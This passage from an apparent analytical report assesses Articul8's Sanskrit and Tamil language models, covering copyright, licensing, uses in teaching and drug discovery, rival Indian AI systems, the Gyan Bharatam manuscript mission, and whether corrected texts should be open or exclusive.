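The copyright status of the corrected texts is the hardest to determine. Copyright in India usually lasts for the author's lifetime plus 60 years, so Kālidāsa's verses are free to use, but a recent translation of them isn't. In a 2007 case about edited court judgments, India's Supreme Court decided that fixing mistakes and adding citations took too little creativity to earn copyright, but dividing the text into numbered paragraphs took enough. If a court treated Sanskrit the same way, a proofread scan might have no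 protection. Word division and notes on grammar might have some, because a scholar dividing *ātmātat* has to choose between Śaṅkara's reading and Madhva's. An exclusive partnership would therefore depend less on copyright than on the contract and on keeping the files private.

Rao reports that the college also works with IIT Madras, so it is unclear what "exclusive" means here. The terms may apply only to commercial partners, may include IIT Madras as part of the same project, or may have changed since June.

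The licence from the parent company is a weak point in a plan that stresses Indian ownership. Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras, reports that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Nothing suggests that the government wants to restrict software for reading Sanskrit. Still, if an Indian company owned Laya's parameters but depended on an American firm for the software around them, a decision made abroad could end its updates or its right to use that software. A permanent licence and a working copy on Indian servers would remove most of this risk.

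The parent's ownership may change too, so a college that signs under the current owners could later be working with different ones. Echeverri, a partner at Adara, wrote in *Announcing our investment in Articul8* that Intel and DigitalBridge were still backing the company, and that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had agreed to buy DigitalBridge.

### Teaching and preservation

The proposed uses of the models include education, preservation, drug discovery, metallurgy and chemistry. Education is the most realistic because existing programs do parts of the work well. Mistakes also do less harm in a classroom than in a laboratory, as long as a teacher sees them.

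A language model can help people identify the palm-leaf manuscripts they have, though preserving the leaves takes careful storage and good photographs. Bundles often contain loose leaves with no title, and a retrieval program could compare a few readable lines with a collection of known texts and suggest which work a leaf came from. If nothing matched, the leaf might belong to a lost work, or the software might have misread it, and a scholar would have to look.

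### Old metallurgy and chemistry

Sanskrit has a large technical literature on metals and minerals. The *Rasaratnasamuccaya*, a medieval work on alchemy, describes how to make zinc by heating its ore in an aubergine-shaped vessel and condensing the vapour below. The method is clever because zinc boils at about the temperature at which it leaves its ore, and the vapour turns back into oxide in air. Archaeologists have dug up vessels of this shape at Zawar, in Rajasthan, where people smelted zinc on a large scale.

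A model that read such texts well would help historians, who could search hundreds of works for descriptions that match what they find in the ground. A modern smelter would probably learn very little about zinc from it, because engineers now understand the process better than the medieval author did. Forgotten alloys or surface treatments are more likely to be useful to industry, but a metallurgist would have to make each one and measure it.

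These texts are risky for a model because some of their words have several meanings. *Rasa* can mean juice, taste, the fluid that the body first makes from food, or the emotional flavour of a poem, but in alchemy it usually means mercury. A model that had learned the word mainly from poetry and medicine could turn a recipe for a mercury compound into one for a herbal juice. Sanskrit grammar wouldn't help it avoid the mistake, since the word has the same endings in every sense.

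### From an old recipe to a medicine

Drug discovery is the most ambitious of the proposed uses, and it has a famous precedent in Chinese medicine. Around 1970, the chemist Tu Youyou and her team searched for a malaria drug by reviewing more than 2,000 traditional preparations and testing over 380 extracts from about 200 herbs on infected mice. Extracts of sweet wormwood gave inconsistent results. Tu then noticed that a fourth-century handbook described soaking the plant in water and wringing out the juice, with no mention of boiling. She suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient, switched to a solvent with a low boiling point, and got an extract that cleared the parasite. The ingredient, artemisinin, became the basis of the standard treatment for malaria.

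Suppose a team wanted to try the same with Sanskrit medical texts. A good model could help in four ways:

1. It could find the right disease. A search for "malaria" would find nothing, but the texts describe fevers that return on the third or fourth day, *tṛtīyaka* and *caturthaka*, which is how some kinds of malaria behave.
2. It could list the plants that each text prescribes and flag doubtful names. *Brāhmī*, for example, can mean either of two unrelated plants, *Bacopa monnieri* and *Centella asiatica*.
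3. It could extract the method, including the part of the plant, the season, and whether to boil it. Tu's clue was of this kind.
4. It could work out which recipes are independent. Medical authors copied from one another, so ten books with the same recipe may be no better evidence than one.

All the evidence that the recipe works would still have to come from elsewhere. A botanist has to collect the plant and confirm its species. Chemists prepare extracts, and biologists test whether they kill the parasite without also killing human cells. If an extract works, the chemists isolate the compound responsible and determine its structure. The drug then needs animal studies to find a safe dose, trials in people, and a reliable manufacturing method. This takes many years, and most candidates fail.

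The model could still be worth having, because it affects which plants the laboratory tests first. Suppose that one plant in 100 has a useful effect, and that a laboratory can afford to test 100. Its chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the old texts raised the success rate to three in 100, the chance would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

These rates are invented, and the second calculation assumes what Articul8 would need to show. A laboratory could check this by testing plants the model picked alongside randomly chosen ones, without telling the testers which are which. I found no such trial of Laya.

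Using Laya to find drugs also poses a commercial problem, because Indian patent law excludes traditional knowledge. A company that found an effective recipe in a Sanskrit text couldn't patent it. The company might patent a new compound or a new way of making one, but most of the work behind that patent would be laboratory work. India's Traditional Knowledge Digital Library already translates old medical formulations for patent examiners so that they can reject applications to patent them. For investors to earn drug income from Laya, someone would first have to found a drug company.

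### The other systems

Articul8 is entering a market with many competitors. The table compares the main Indian systems that could compete with Laya and Sol or supply parts for them. "Not found" again means no statement turned up.

| System | Purpose | Languages | Available to download? | Classical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat | Speech, translation and OCR for education | 22 Indian languages in the tutoring app | Yes | No special focus found, but OCR could help |
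| Chariot-1 | Text and speech | 12 scripts in its shared alphabet; speech in English and 10 Indian languages, including Tamil | The alphabet is open source; not found for the models | Not found |
| Sarvam | General-purpose text and speech | Speech recognition in 22 languages, speech generation in 11 | Yes, for Sarvam 30B | No special focus found |
| BharatGen | Government-owned language model | Several; full list not found | Not found | Not found |
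| BharatiyaGPT | Conversation based on manuscripts | Not found | Not found | Main purpose |
| SANTHAM | Translation | Sanskrit to Tamil | Not found | Not found |
| IIT Madras's Tirukkuṟaḷ model | In development | Tamil | Not found | Main purpose |

We found sizes for few of the developers' models. Sarvam's two larger models have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Chariot-1 comes in three sizes, but its launch coverage doesn't give their parameter counts. Size would be a poor way to rank these systems, since a model that only recognises speech can be far smaller than one that answers questions about philosophy.

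**Bodhan AI**, a centre for AI in education that started at IIT Madras, is the clearest contrast with Articul8's plan. In September 2026 it released four models with AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at IIT Madras. The Week (2026) reports that developers can download the models or use them over the internet on Indian servers. Mitesh Khapra, who leads the research, said Bodhan wants to "build with the ecosystem, not compete with it" and to save every institution from repeating the same work.

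Bodhan's models aren't wholly Indian in origin. It made its speech recogniser by further training an open model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Developers who call Indian AI "sovereign" may mean that Indians built the model from scratch, or only that Indians hold a copy and run it in India. A local copy is usually enough for a school that wants its tutor to keep working. Articul8 could provide that kind of sovereignty if it built Laya on an open-weight model and gave the Indian company full control of the result.

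**Chariot-1** was built from scratch, according to the official statement in Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Its most interesting feature for Sanskrit is IndicShift, a shared alphabet that represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 letters. Most Indian scripts descend from the same ancestor and have matching letters, so the word *dharma* is spelled with equivalent letters in Devanagari (धर्म) and Telugu script (ధర్మ). An ordinary tokenizer treats these as unrelated strings. A shared alphabet can make them the same string, so what the model learns from one also applies to the other.

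This could help Sanskrit more than most languages, because scribes and printers have used whichever script was local. In the Tamil country, that was traditionally Grantha, the script of many palm-leaf manuscripts in Chennai's libraries. It isn't clear whether IndicShift includes Grantha. Modern Tamil script suits Sanskrit less well, because a single letter can stand for sounds that Sanskrit distinguishes.

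Chariot's developers report up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's GPT tokenizer on Indian text. That figure means little without the GPT tokenizer's version, because OpenAI's newer tokenizers handle Indian scripts far better than GPT-2's did. More usefully, the developers also report that their models did 5 to 8 percent better on Indian languages for the same amount of computing.

The Indian government backs both **Sarvam** and **BharatGen**. Mathrubhumi reports that Sarvam's state support, in money and computing, is worth 246.72 crore rupees (roughly $27 million at 90 rupees to the dollar). That is close to the lower end of what Articul8 wanted to raise. Sarvam's speech recogniser covers all 22 of India's constitutionally listed languages, including Sanskrit and Tamil. Digital India, a government site, describes BharatGen as the country's first government-owned large language model.

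India also runs BHASHINI, a public service that developers can use to add translation and speech to their software. PIB, the government's press office, says BHASHINI handles voice in 22 languages and text in 36, and hosts more than 350 models and datasets. A small team with a good Sanskrit program could reach many users through it without building a business of its own.

BharatiyaGPT looks like Articul8's most direct competitor. Its maker, ImmverseAI, showed it to heads of government at an AI summit in New Delhi. The Hitavada's *ImmverseAI's 'BharatiyaGPT' lauded by PM, 20 global leaders* calls it the first large language model built on India's manuscript heritage. Praise from visiting leaders is no better evidence of quality than Sitharaman's speech in Chennai.

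The two remaining systems are narrower. SANTHAM translates Sanskrit directly into Tamil, so it can keep distinctions that would be lost in English. Sanskrit and Tamil both have familiar and polite words for "you" (*tvam* and *bhavān* in Sanskrit, *nī* and *nīṅkaḷ* in Tamil). English has only "you", so a translator working through English has to guess how a student in a Sanskrit dialogue is addressing his teacher. IIT Madras's planned model of the Tirukkuṟaḷ centres on a single work, short enough for scholars to check every couplet. Sol would presumably have to cover much more, which would make it harder for its developers to verify.

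### Gyan Bharatam

The largest source of new text may be the Gyan Bharatam Mission, a public programme to conserve one crore (ten million) manuscripts. Sitharaman announced it in the 2025–26 budget, according to ThePrint's *Govt rolls out Gyan Bharatam Mission to conserve 1 crore manuscripts*. In the same budget she announced a national digital repository of Indian knowledge systems to share the manuscripts' contents. Prime Minister Narendra Modi later launched a portal to speed up digitisation and give the public access, according to PMINDIA, his official site.

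Officials disagree on how many manuscripts there are. Modi spoke of about ten million in India, in which case the mission aims to cover all of them. If the parliamentary committee's figure of 22.5 million is right, the mission would leave out more than half. The estimates may differ partly because some count bundles and others count works, and a bundle can contain several works or only part of one.

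Digitising ten million manuscripts by 2031 is a demanding target. Doing it all in the five years from 2027 would mean photographing two million a year, or about 5,500 a day. The mission has already begun, so the required rate is lower, but libraries still have to find each manuscript, repair it if necessary and record what it is.

How much this helps language models depends on what the repository holds. If it holds only photographs, the expensive work of turning them into checked text would remain, and Articul8's access to the college's scholars would become more valuable because there would be far more pages to correct. If it offered checked text that anyone could reuse, Articul8's exclusive partnership would lose much of its value. No source found gives the terms on which companies could train models on the collection.

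The clearest link between Articul8's work and state support for Sanskrit is Sitharaman, who announced the manuscript mission as finance minister and launched the company's platform a year and a half later. None of the sources found for this report mentions public funding for Laya or Sol, or connects either model to the long-running dispute in Tamil Nadu over the place of Sanskrit and Tamil.

### Exclusive or open?

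Someone has to pay scholars to correct texts, and a company that gives the results away may not earn the money back. Rivals could quickly copy a corrected Rāmāyaṇa and use it in a cheaper product. Exclusive terms give investors a reason to pay upfront. They might also suit the college, which could promise to work with only one company in return for more money or a say in how the model explains its texts.

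Government grants are another way to pay for language models. The government bore much of Sarvam's cost, and Sarvam released a model that anyone can download. But governments change their priorities, and a ministry that funds a model of Sanskrit philosophy may want to influence its answers about history.

Khapra's worry about repeated work applies strongly to classical texts. If Articul8, ImmverseAI and IIT Madras each keep their corrections private, three groups may pay scholars to fix the same misprints in the same edition of the Bhagavad Gītā. That would waste both money and the time of good Sanskritists, who are few.

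Mistakes are also more likely to go uncorrected when texts are kept secret. A reader who notices a wrong word division in an open text can report it, and everyone who uses the text benefits. If the text is hidden inside a product, the reader sees only the answer that the mistake produced. Much of the field already works in the open. Anyone can use Sanskrit Heritage and Vidyut, and ByT5-Sanskrit was trained on texts that other people had put online. If Articul8 used any of these tools or texts, it would be fair to ask the company for something in return.

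No published criticism of Articul8's venture itself turned up. That isn't much of an endorsement, since outside scholars have had nothing to test.

An open release may also leave out things scholars need. If Articul8 released only Laya's parameters, scholars could run the model but couldn't see which edition it was trained on. Releasing only the corrected texts would let them check every word, but not test how well the model handles them. The texts would be more useful to scholars, who could correct them, print them, teach from them and use them with later models.

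The texts may also be what makes Laya worth buying. If so, releasing them at once would give competitors most of what the investors paid for. A delay of perhaps three years would give the company time to earn money from them. Meanwhile, outside scholars could use the platform for free and report errors. The contract with the college should also require the company to hand over the corrected texts if it closes or changes owners. Whether the present contract does so isn't public.
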